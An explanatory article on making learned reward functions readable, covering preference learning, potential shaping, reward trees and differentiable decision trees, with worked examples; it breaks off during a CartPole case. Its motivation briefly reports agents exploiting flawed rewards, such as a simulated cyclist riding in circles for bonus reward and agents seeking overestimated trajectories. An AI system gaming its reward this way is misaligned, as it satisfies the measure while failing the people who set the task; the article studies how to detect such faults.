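# Making learned reward functions readable: reward trees, simplification, saliency and retraining tests

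## What a learned reward function is and why people want to read it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, for each step. Training changes the agent's behaviour to make the sum of these rewards large. The reward function is the rule that produces the rewards, and designers use it to specify what they want from the agent. The rule is easy to write for a game, because the score already exists, but harder for a task like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how to express such a goal in terms of a robot's sensors, and that a rough approximation often produces an agent that scores well without doing what anyone wanted.

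Researchers therefore fit the rule to human judgements instead. The result is called a learned reward, or reward model, and is usually a neural network. Designers no longer have to write the goal down, but nobody can tell what the goal is by reading the network's numerical weights.

### States, actions and returns

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses a small task in which an agent moves around a grid and tries to reach a goal block. The agent sees the grid as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. Each run starts with the goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner, chosen at random. The state is the situation at a given moment (here, where the agent and the goal are), and an action is a move. A step onto the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

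The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One run of the agent, written out as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Often the sum gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so with γ = 0.9 an agent that reaches the goal on its second step gets a return of 0.9, and one that needs ten steps gets about 0.39. One policy is better than another if its average return is higher.

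### Learning the reward from comparisons

Suppose nobody can write the rule "1 on the goal, 0 elsewhere", but people can recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed a person two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them. While the agent acted and trained on the current estimate of the reward, the person compared pairs of clips from its runs, and the reward network was trained to fit all the answers so far. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

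An answer such as "A is better" contains no rewards, so the method needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on them. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

Here G is the return of a clip, which Christiano and colleagues calculated as an undiscounted sum of rewards. Suppose the agent reaches the goal in clip A, which has a return of 1, and wanders about in clip B, which has a return of 0. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the model gives a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%, that the person prefers A. If A had a return of 3, the probability would be 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

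Training uses this formula to infer rewards from people's choices. Each preference label has a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Gradient descent changes the network's rewards to minimize the total penalty over all labels. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the 73% to 71% and means that no prediction can exceed 95%.

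The Bradley-Terry formula is more a convenience than a theory of human values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that what people value is really a single number. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) instead used Thurstone's model, which replaces the exponentials with a normal curve, and noted that the two models often behave similarly in practice. Bradley-Terry remains the common choice for learning from clips, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026).

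The formula's probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 5 to both leaves it at 73%. Because the labels did not determine where zero was, Christiano and colleagues had to rescale their learned rewards to an average of zero.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. If the agent in the grid moves around in the middle and never reaches a corner, the reward may be wrong, or it may be fine and the agent may not have reached the goal often enough during training to learn it. The agent's behavior looks the same in both cases, and Michaud and colleagues give this as a reason to examine the reward directly. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make the same point and add that training each policy in a complex environment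 takes a lot of computation. This makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards, let alone test each one under every condition it might meet later.

A learned reward can be wrong even when its results look good. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example in which the training data shows a dashboard light coming on whenever the human driver brakes, and the learned reward gives credit for braking while the light is on. The light has nothing to do with why the driver braked, but the results look right as long as the two occur together. This fault is called causal confusion, which means that a learned reward relies on something that merely accompanied good behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, in which the agent that trained alongside the reward may behave well even though the same reward, once frozen,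 fails to train a new agent from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues grant that a learned reward that works only for the agent it was trained with may be enough for someone who needs a passable policy in exactly the training environment and is willing to throw the reward away. But much of the point of learning a reward is to reuse it with a stronger algorithm or in a different setting. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and a reward that works only for its original agent doesn't fit any part of that description.

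### Whether objectives are easier to read than policies

Most of the effort so far has gone into explaining the policy rather than the reward. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain the agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions or a single action, with no category for the learned reward.

Michaud and colleagues use a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky to argue for reading the reward function rather than the policy. A friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict where the drive will end, and that destination is simpler to describe than the route. They expect the same to hold for many agents, and the gap to widen. As agents become more capable, their ways of reaching a goal could quickly grow more complex,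 while the complexity of what humans want should stay constant or grow slowly. An error in the reward may therefore be easier to notice in the reward function than in a policy trained on it, and a reader can check the reward function before training any policy.

This seems plausible, but it is an expectation based on an analogy, and Michaud and colleagues measured neither kind of complexity. They also acknowledge two limits. Human objectives are not simple, because if they were, people could write them down and there would be no need to learn them. Someone also still has to study policies, because a policy can go wrong through poor training even when its reward is right.

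Another gap in the argument is that it compares an objective with a policy, while the reader has a network that computes rewards from pixels or sensor readings. The objective "get to the airport" is simple to state, but a network that detects from a camera image whether the car has arrived may be as complicated as the one that steers it. Even when a reward is perfectly correct, its goal can be hard to recognize, because many different sets of numbers can express the same goal.

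### How different numbers can mean the same goal

Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the better policy better. A less obvious change does the same. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r for a step from s to the next state s′ by

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should do. To see why the change is harmless, write out the new return of a run that starts in s₀:

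[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). They cancel. So do the terms in Φ(s₂), and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. After n steps only the two ends are left:

new return = old return − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The last term disappears in both of the usual cases. If the run ends, the final state has potential zero by convention. If the run goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the term, provided that the potentials are bounded. This leaves a shift of −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't affect that state, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the starting state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ over the possible starting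 states, which is also the same for all policies.

For example, in a corridor of three squares, an agent needs two steps to get from the first square to the goal in the third. The rewards for the two steps are 0 and 1, so with a discount of 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Suppose each square's potential is minus its distance to the goal, which gives −2, −1 and 0.

| Step | Old reward | Shaped reward |
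|---|---|---|
| First to second square | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 |
| Second square to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 2 |
| Return | 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9 |

The return has gone up by 2, which is minus the potential of the first square. An agent that stands still for one step before setting off has an original return of 0.81. Its shaped reward for standing still is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, so its new return is 0.2 + 0.99 + 1.62 = 2.81. This is also a rise of 2, so the agent that sets off immediately is still ahead by 0.09. Yet someone who saw only the shaped rewards, 0.2 for standing still, 1.1 for the first step and 2 for the second, would be unlikely to guess that the original reward was 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise.

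Other bonuses can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles. If the bonus is based on a potential, the cyclist loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, so riding in a circle gains nothing. The paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that is sure to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

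Preference labels are not always enough to distinguish the shaped versions either. If two complete trajectories start in the same state, shaping changes both returns equally, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories cannot rule out any shaping whose potential is equal at all starting states. Nor can they determine the reward on steps that no run in the training environment can reach, which could matter if the reward is later used in an environment where those steps are possible. Comparing fragments narrows the possibilities a great deal because fragments begin and end in different states, and in principle it determines the reward on every possible step. But the proof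 requires infinite data, fragments of every length and people whose errors follow the formula exactly. With real labels, the network may learn a shaped and noisy version of the reward its designers intended.

Klassen mentions using the best return obtainable from each state as its potential, which makes the best achievable shaped return zero everywhere. In the corridor, those potentials are 0.9, 1 and 0, so the two correct steps now earn 0 each and standing still at the start earns −0.09. The shaped reward has become a list of right and wrong moves, which is a policy. The airport argument therefore holds for a reward in its plain form but can fail completely for an equivalent one. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that the equivalence also has a practical limit. Shaping doesn't change the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find, so training on two theoretically equivalent rewards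 may produce different results.

### Four ways to deal with it

Researchers have proposed four responses. Bewley and Lecue avoid the opaque network and build the reward as a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that ends in one number. Jenner and Gleave keep the network but search for the simplest equivalent reward and draw that. Michaud and colleagues probe the network as it is, using inputs altered by hand and saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect the output. McKinney and colleagues freeze the reward, train a fresh policy on it and look at how that policy does. These are not quite rival approaches, as Adam Gleave is an author of three of the four papers. A tree is only useful if it performs nearly as well as a network. The methods that produce a picture or diagram only help if a person looking at it notices the fault, which needs to be tested. All four began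 with grids, video games and simple simulated control tasks, so it is an open question how much of this applies to reward models that score text.

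## The case for building the reward as a decision tree

Bewley and Lecue illustrate their decision-tree reward, or reward tree, with a toy environment that has one state variable, s, and one action variable, a, both between 0 and 1. The tree first tests whether s is at least 0.5. If it isn't, the reward is −1. If it is, the tree tests whether a is at least 0.6, and the reward is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Every step an agent takes falls into exactly one of the tree's three leaves, and anyone can work out the reward for a step by hand.

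A reader can then calculate a trajectory's return by counting the steps in each leaf. A ten-step trajectory with three steps in the leaf worth −1, two in the leaf worth 0 and five in the leaf worth 1 has a return of −3 + 0 + 5 = 2. On a graph of a against s, each leaf covers a rectangle. With many variables, each leaf covers a box in a space with too many dimensions to draw, but the calculation is the same.

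### Between a linear model and a network

Early work on learning rewards from preferences often used a linear model, which multiplies each measured quantity, or feature, by a weight and adds the results. Such a model is easy to read, but *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) argues that it can't express enough for complex tasks. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated jet has to chase another jet, ideally staying 20 units away from it and never dropping below an altitude of 50. A linear reward has a single weight for distance, so it must either always rise or always fall as distance increases, and it can't peak at 20. It also can't drop suddenly at an altitude of 50.

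A deep network can do both, but nobody can read it. Bewley and colleagues propose the tree as a "third way" between the two. A tree can mark out a band around 20 with two tests on distance, and apply the penalty with one test on altitude.

They also argue that the diagram of a reward tree is the function the agent trains on, whereas an explanation of a network is usually an approximation of it. This matters because training pushes an agent towards whatever has a high reward. Even if an approximation is accurate almost everywhere, the agent may still end up in the one region where it is wrong. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), which covers the same aircraft experiments, adds that a learned reward is both a model of what people prefer and the cause of what the agent does. Someone who can follow the reward can therefore trace the agent's behaviour back to people's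 preferences.

The tree describes the learned reward exactly, but that reward is still only an estimate of what people wanted. Some rewards that are easy for a linear model are also awkward for a tree, so "between" is not quite the right word. A tree with 20 leaves can output at most 20 different rewards, so it can only approximate a smooth slope with steps. In the simplest of the aircraft tasks, following another jet in formation, the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. A linear model could match it exactly, but a tree small enough to read can't. Because the reward is constant within each leaf, if a leaf covers all distances from 43 to 73, an agent that closes in from 70 to 50 gets no extra reward.

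### Estimating a return for each trajectory

Gradient descent does not work on an ordinary tree because it needs small changes in the model to produce small changes in the loss. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, because no step in the data lies between the old value and the new one. Gradient descent can train trees with soft splits, but Bewley and colleagues rejected such trees for the aircraft work because the tests in them combine several features and are far harder to read. Bewley and Lecue had earlier divided the problem into four stages instead of using gradient descent, and the later papers keep those stages but change how most of them work.

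The first stage ignores the tree. It treats each trajectory as a single item, like a player in a chess rating list, and estimates its return g from the comparisons. Bewley and Lecue used a simplified form of Thurstone's model known as Case V. Each label y is the probability that the first of two trajectories is better, and the model converts it into a gap between their returns with the function N⁻¹, the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution. A label of 0.5 means a gap of 0, and a label of 0.9 means a gap of 1.28. The estimated returns are the ones that fit all these gaps best by least squares:

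g = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ N⁻¹(y)

Each row of the matrix A records one comparison, with 1 for the first trajectory, −1 for the second and 0 for the others. Suppose a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, each with a label of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 1.28 between returns. No three returns can satisfy all three labels, because the gap between 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The least-squares solution gives returns of 0.85, 0 and −0.85.

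A label of exactly 1 would mean an infinite gap, so Bewley and Lecue kept all labels between 0.1 and 0.9. They converted the 0-to-10 ratings from their survey of 62 people to labels in that range.

The later papers switched to the Bradley-Terry model, partly to match other research and partly to avoid this clipping, which biases the probabilities. They use gradient descent to find the returns that minimize the same total penalty as for a reward network. Bewley and Lecue had earlier tried Bradley-Terry and dropped it, because most trajectories got values close to 0 while a few got values several orders of magnitude larger, and because one mistaken label could reorder much of the ranking. By contrast, Bewley and colleagues found that the choice of model makes little difference. The fitting methods may explain part of this conflict. The two algorithms that Bewley and Lecue tried normally output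 the exponential of the return, which exaggerates differences between high returns, whereas the later papers fit the return itself.

Bewley and colleagues then rescale the returns so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length, and shift them so that they all have the same sign. Neither change affects the order of the returns. But the sign can affect the agent's behavior if it can end an episode early, because positive rewards encourage it to keep going and negative ones encourage it to finish. They used negative rewards for a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success, and positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length. They also report, anecdotally, that rewards of one sign are easier to compare when reading a tree.

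### Dividing the return among the leaves

The second stage turns returns for whole trajectories into rewards for single steps. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps and spends nᵢₗ of them in leaf l, the reward of the leaf is

rₗ = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢₗ

This formula spreads each trajectory's return evenly over its steps, then gives each leaf the average value of the steps that fall in it. For example, take three trajectories of ten steps each and a tree with two leaves, A and B.

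| Trajectory | Estimated return | Steps in A | Steps in B | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.8 |

Each step is worth 1 in trajectory 1, 0.5 in trajectory 2 and 0 in trajectory 3. Leaf A contains eight steps worth 1 and four worth 0.5, so its reward is the average, 10 / 12 = 0.83. Leaf B contains two steps worth 1, six worth 0.5 and ten worth 0, so its reward is 5 / 18 = 0.28. Trajectory 1 has eight steps in leaf A and two in leaf B, so its predicted return is 8 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.28 = 7.2.

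The predicted returns keep the right order, but the gap between best and worst has shrunk from 10 to 4.4. Leaf B's positive reward may also be too high. Trajectory 3 spent all its time in B and has an estimated return of 0, which suggests that B is worth nothing. B's reward is positive only because the two better trajectories passed through it. This does no harm with two leaves and a fixed number of steps, because the best policy is still to spend as much time as possible in A, but with more leaves it can distort the trade-offs between them.

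In this example, rewards of 1.25 for A and 0 for B are clearly better because they reproduce all three returns exactly, and ordinary least squares would find them. But Bewley and Lecue tried least squares and found the results brittle, with extreme rewards for leaves that only a very good or very bad trajectory had visited, even for a single step. Suppose trajectory 1 spends eight steps in A, one in B and one in a new leaf C that no other trajectory visits. Least squares gives C a reward of 0. If noise in the labels then raises the estimated return of trajectory 1 from 10 to 13, least squares assigns the whole increase to the single step in C, and C's reward rises from 0 to 3. With the time-weighted average, it rises only from 1 to 1.3.

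Using the average also makes the next stage much faster. When a leaf splits in two, only the two new leaves need new rewards, whereas least squares would have to solve for all the leaves again. Bewley and Lecue also adapted TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating players of team video games, by treating leaves as players, trajectories as teams and preferences as match results. It produced plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but they ruled it out because it had the same problem as least squares. They would have had to run it again for every possible split, which would have taken seconds each time.

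The average is stable and fast to compute, but it can't separate things that always occur together. Suppose every run that enters one corridor of a maze goes on to reach the food, and every run spends as much time in the corridor as at the food. The corridor and the food get the same reward, so an agent in the corridor has no reason to go on. This is the causal confusion described earlier, and Bewley and Lecue suspect that something close to it happened in their own maze task when they used the survey labels. More labels on the same runs wouldn't help. The data would need to include runs in which the agent enters the corridor but doesn't reach the food.

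Reward trees, as reward networks usually do, assume that people judge a trajectory by adding up the value of its steps. Bewley and Lecue defend this assumption as mathematically convenient but admit that it may not describe how people actually judge. People tend to remember the end of an experience and its most intense moments, and they may give credit for what an agent nearly did or seemed about to do. To reduce the memory bias, the survey showed the two trajectories side by side as looping videos with no time limit.

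### Growing the tree and cutting it back

The third stage determines the tree's tests, starting from a single leaf and adding one test at a time. Each candidate test is a combination of a leaf to split, a feature and a threshold. In the later papers, the candidate thresholds are all the midpoints between neighbouring values of a feature in the data. In a task with 30 features and 200 trajectories of 20 steps each, the first split alone has up to 120,000 candidates.

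Bewley and Lecue picked the test that most reduced the variation within leaves, measured by the residual sum of squares:

RSS(l) = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ / Tᵢ − rₗ)²

In the example, a tree with a single leaf gives every step a reward of 0.5 and has an RSS of 5. Splitting the leaf into A and B lowers the RSS to 0.67 + 2.11 = 2.78, a reduction of 2.22. This reduction is the standard criterion for choosing splits in regression trees, so Bewley and Lecue could use existing fast software almost unchanged.

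A reward should predict which of two trajectories people prefer, and low variation within leaves is not the same goal. Bewley and colleagues therefore changed the criterion to the number of wrongly predicted preferences, also called the 0-1 loss, and at each step they choose the test that reduces it most. The tree with a single leaf predicts a return of 5 for all three trajectories. A tie counts as an error, so if the data contains a label for each pair, all three predictions are wrong before the split and right after it.

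At that point the new criterion stops growing the tree because no errors are left, while the old one would keep splitting because the RSS is still well above zero. In the aircraft tasks, trees grown by the old criterion tended to expand rapidly on the first few preferences, while those grown by the new one expanded more gradually. Bewley and colleagues take this as a sign that the new criterion is less likely to overfit small datasets. They also tried splitting on the full Bradley-Terry penalty, which accounts for how strongly the tree predicts each preference, but this was much slower and more likely to overfit.

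Both criteria are greedy: they pick the best test at each step without looking ahead. If two tests help only in combination, neither looks useful alone. The new criterion is more vulnerable to this because the tree stops growing as soon as no single test reduces the errors. Bewley and colleagues list better search among the improvements still to be made.

The fourth stage removes tests again. In the later papers it repeatedly merges the two leaves whose merger does the least damage, until only one leaf remains, and then picks the tree from this sequence that minimizes

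0-1 loss + αL

where L is the number of leaves and α is the penalty for each of them. Bewley and Lecue removed tests in the reverse order of growth and used a squared error on the labels instead of the 0-1 loss, but with the same kind of penalty. Bewley and colleagues define the 0-1 loss as a count but report it as a proportion, with random guessing at 0.5. If the penalty also applies to the proportion, their α of 0.005 means that a leaf has to correct at least five preferences in every thousand to be worth keeping.

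The penalty α determines how readable the tree is. The aircraft trees could grow to 100 leaves but ended up with about 20. Smaller trees may also be better rewards. Bewley and colleagues cite *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien and colleagues, 2022), which found that a model with more capacity is more likely to pick up accidental patterns. But there is no correct value of α. Bewley and Lecue used 0.01 in all four environments and found the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to it, so a reader may be looking at one of several trees that fit the labels about equally well.

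The four stages run many times, because the agent keeps producing new trajectories and people keep labelling them. Bewley and Lecue started each update from the existing tree. The later papers start again from a single leaf each time, because the old method often kept poor tests chosen from the first few labels. The tests still tend to stabilise as the data accumulates, since each update adds a smaller share of it. But restarting loses the history that Bewley and Lecue could draw, which showed every split and merger of leaves between batches of labels. In one maze run, four leaves merged into one at the fourth batch, and another leaf lasted from the second batch to the end while its reward changed only slightly.

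### Choosing which pairs to compare

About 600 labels take an hour of a person's time, while 200 trajectories make 19,900 possible pairs. Bewley and Lecue therefore designed a rule for picking pairs that favours trajectories that might be very good. For each trajectory they calculated an optimistic return, known as an upper confidence bound:

uᵢ = predicted return + λ × standard deviation of the prediction

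They set λ to 2 and calculate the standard deviation from the variances of the leaves. Each leaf's variance vₗ is its RSS divided by the number of steps in it, and the variance of a trajectory's return is Σₗ nᵢₗ² vₗ.

In the worked example, leaf B is less certain than leaf A, with a variance of 0.117 against 0.056, because it mixes steps from good and bad trajectories. The optimistic returns of trajectories 1, 2 and 3 are 11.2, 9.5 and 9.6. Trajectory 3 has the lowest predicted return but ranks above trajectory 2 on optimistic return, because all ten of its steps are in leaf B.

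The chance of picking a pair rises with the sum of its two optimistic returns. The rule excludes pairs that already have a label, and after the first comparison it requires one of the two trajectories to have been in an earlier comparison. Otherwise the labels could form separate groups with no comparison to link their scales. Bewley and Lecue give several reasons for using optimistic returns. Doing so directs labels to uncertain trajectories, where they are most informative. It also exposes trajectories whose predicted return is too high. Such overestimates are the dangerous errors, because an agent will seek out those trajectories. Finally, it helps the reward function distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, so that the agent doesn't get stuck at a mediocre level.

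Bewley and Lecue's second rule made each batch of labels larger than the one before. If labels arrive at a constant rate while the agent is still producing trajectories, early trajectories take part in far more comparisons than late ones. In a run with 600 labels and 200 episodes, the first ten episodes got one label and the last ten got 59.

It is unclear how much the optimistic rule contributed. The rule needs the tree to update between labels, but the survey of 62 people collected all its answers over a week before the only update, so its pairs were essentially random. Bewley and Lecue think the results would have been better with the rule working as designed. The aircraft papers drop the rule and compare each new trajectory with about five random earlier ones. Bewley and colleagues call this satisfactory but suggest that choosing pairs more actively might have supplied distinctions that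 one of their trees missed.

### What a reader can do with a reward tree

The simplest way to use the tree is to write it out as rules. Each leaf is a list of conditions joined by "and", and if several leaves have similar rewards, a reader can join their lists with "or". The absence of a test can also be informative. In all of Bewley and Lecue's experiments with human labels, no tree contained a test on an action, so the rewards learned from people's preferences depended only on the situation the agent was in. They are wary of generalising from this.

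If the tree tests only two features, the whole reward can be drawn as a map of coloured rectangles, with the agent's trajectories plotted on top. For the maze, this map shows where the reward is high. With more than two features the rectangles overlap, so Bewley and Lecue average their colours, weighting each rectangle by the number of steps that fall in it. The map then only approximates the reward, although the tree still represents it exactly.

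Each prediction also has a path, the list of tests that led to it. Bewley and colleagues use these paths to explain a whole flight from the chase task, which lasts 20 steps and passes through four leaves. The reward gradually rises for the first 16 steps as the jet closes the distance to between 43.3 and 73, then falls sharply when the altitude drops below 50. They print this as a short text that resembles a nested computer program and lists the tests that apply at each step. They suggest that a trainee pilot could use this text to see where a flight went wrong, and they know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a network.

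A reader can trace the low reward for low altitude back to the data, because the reward of a leaf is an average. The low-altitude leaf contains 30 steps from four flights, which have low estimated returns because of the comparisons they lost. Bewley and colleagues looked up all 49 preferences between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered the leaf next to it. In every case, the preferred flight was the one that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. The same method works on rewards that look wrong, one of which came from a single step of an otherwise good flight.

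This is probably the strongest advantage of the method, and it depends on the time-weighted average as much as on the tree. Any tree gives a path from a step to its reward. The average adds a path from the reward back to particular trajectories and from there to particular labels, so a person who disagrees with a rule can find the judgements behind it and check them. The link from trajectories to labels is less exact than the others because the first stage estimates all the returns together, so a flight's return depends partly on comparisons that didn't include it. The 49 preferences are therefore the most direct reason for the low reward, but not the only one.

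Bewley and Lecue also produce report cards, which describe an episode in words by listing the leaves the agent visited and the reward it earned in each. They compare two late episodes of a simulated car meant to drive to a goal. Both episodes were in the top 10% by learned reward, but the cards show that the car earned its reward near the goal in one and by driving straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other, a difference that the total return would have hidden. Adding up the same figures over a training run gives a separate learning curve for each leaf, which shows when the agent began to rely on that leaf.

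### Who chooses the features

All of this assumes that the features mean something to the reader. In the aircraft simulator, a state is 37 numbers giving the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of the two jets, and an action is four numbers. A single step consists of the state before, the action and the state after, which makes 78 numbers. A tree built on these might test one coordinate of one jet's position, which means little without the others. Bewley and colleagues therefore consulted engineers with experience of aerospace simulation and defined 30 features by hand. These include the distance between the jets, the g-force on the pilot's jet, and the angle between the direction it is pointing and the direction of the other jet.

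One objection is that a reward tree brings back the problem that learned rewards were supposed to solve, because its list of features is already a partial description of what people want. In the extreme case, a tree for a cleaning robot could consist of one test, "is the table clean?", and be perfectly readable. All the difficulty would be in defining "clean", and the reader would have to trust whoever wrote the definition.

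Bewley and colleagues can reply that listing what might matter is much easier than deciding how much each thing matters and where the thresholds are. Engineers can agree that g-force is relevant without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable. The team used one list of 30 features for all three tasks and tried to avoid features that would give away the answer to any of them. They also expect that a real application would combine learning from comparisons with some knowledge that experts can state outright.

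The experiments don't show how well this works when the list omits a feature that matters. The labels came from oracles whose reward functions used features from the same list of 30, three for the formation task and four for the chase task. A perfect reward was therefore possible in principle, and the experiments tested whether the algorithm could pick out the relevant features. A real pilot may care about something that isn't on the list, such as how smoothly the jet comes out of a turn over several seconds, and the tree could then use only listed features that correlated with it. The neural networks in the comparison received the same features, so the results also don't show what a network might have learned from the 78 raw numbers.

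Readable trees were easier to build in the first paper, because its environments already described their state in quantities such as an angle, a speed or the distance to a goal. Images are harder because an ordinary tree can only test one pixel at a time, and even the 11 by 11 grid that Michaud and colleagues used has 121 brightness values. A rule such as "the pixel in row 3, column 7 is brighter than 0.5" is easy to read, but it doesn't explain what the agent is supposed to do.

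## The case for trees trained by gradient descent on images

A reward tree can avoid the single-pixel problem if each of its tests uses the whole image. Kalra and Brown's workshop paper *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (2022) proposed trees of this kind and gave preliminary evidence from two test domains. Their longer study, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, followed in 2023 and appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, according to its project page.

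Proponents of this approach argue that a reward tree should learn from raw pixels, so that nobody has to choose features by hand, and that a single loss should train the whole tree. They consider Bewley and Lecue's four-stage method complex and object that its later aircraft version still needs hand-made features and regrows the tree at every update. In their method, the designer fixes the number of splits in advance, and gradient descent adjusts all the splits and leaves together.

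### Splits with a probability

A differentiable decision tree replaces each yes/no test with a probability of going left. Kalra and Brown take the basic version from a 2017 paper by Frosst and Hinton:

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b))

x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel, w contains one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability, and β controls how sharply that probability changes.

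Suppose a tree has one split, with a reward of 1 at the left leaf and 0 at the right. For some image, x·w + b is 0.85, so with β = 1 the probability of going left is 0.7. The soft output is the average of the leaf rewards weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The hard output is the reward of the most likely leaf, which is 1. If a small change in the weights raises the probability to 0.71, the soft output rises to 0.71 but the hard output stays at 1, so training uses the soft output.

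A larger β brings the two outputs closer together. With β = 10, the same image goes left with a probability of 0.9998, but a small change in a weight moves the soft output about a hundred times less than before. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which uses similar trees to manage bridges, identifies this as an obstacle to training because a very sharp sigmoid behaves almost like an ordinary yes/no test.

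In a tree with several splits, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The soft output is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by these path probabilities. For the hard output, Kalra and Brown pick the leaf with the highest path probability, which is not always the leaf reached by taking the likelier branch at each split. Suppose the first split sends an image left with a probability of 0.6. The next split on the left divides evenly, so each of its leaves has a path probability of 0.3. The split on the right sends the image to one of its leaves with a probability of 0.9, so that leaf has a path probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the highest in the tree, even though it is on the less likely side of the first split.

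For large images, Kalra and Brown apply a small convolution before the weighted sum. The convolution slides a grid of weights across the image and records how strongly each patch matches the grid. Every split works directly on the image rather than on the output of the split above it, so each decision can in principle be traced to pixels.

### Two kinds of leaf

For a multi-class leaf, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and training gives each a probability. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the leaf's soft reward is the weighted average, 1.7, and its hard reward is the most probable value, 2. For an interpolation leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum. If the range is 0 to 3 and the maximum has two thirds of the weight, the leaf's soft and hard rewards are both 2.

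Kalra and Brown add up the soft rewards over each trajectory and train the tree with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward network. This is much simpler than Bewley and Lecue's four stages, but it loses the link between each leaf's reward and particular trajectories, because that reward results from many small updates that also changed every other part of the tree.

### A hidden fault in CartPole

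CartPole is a standard test in which an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on it. Kalra and Brown defined the true reward as 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. An oracle used this reward to label 2,000 pairs of 20-step sequences from an agent acting at random. The reward tree took the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs, and had three splits and four multi-class leaves worth 0 or 1.

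Kalra and Brown knew that the labels were biased. When an agent acts at random, the pole usually falls long before the cart gets near the edge, so the data contain little evidence that position matters.

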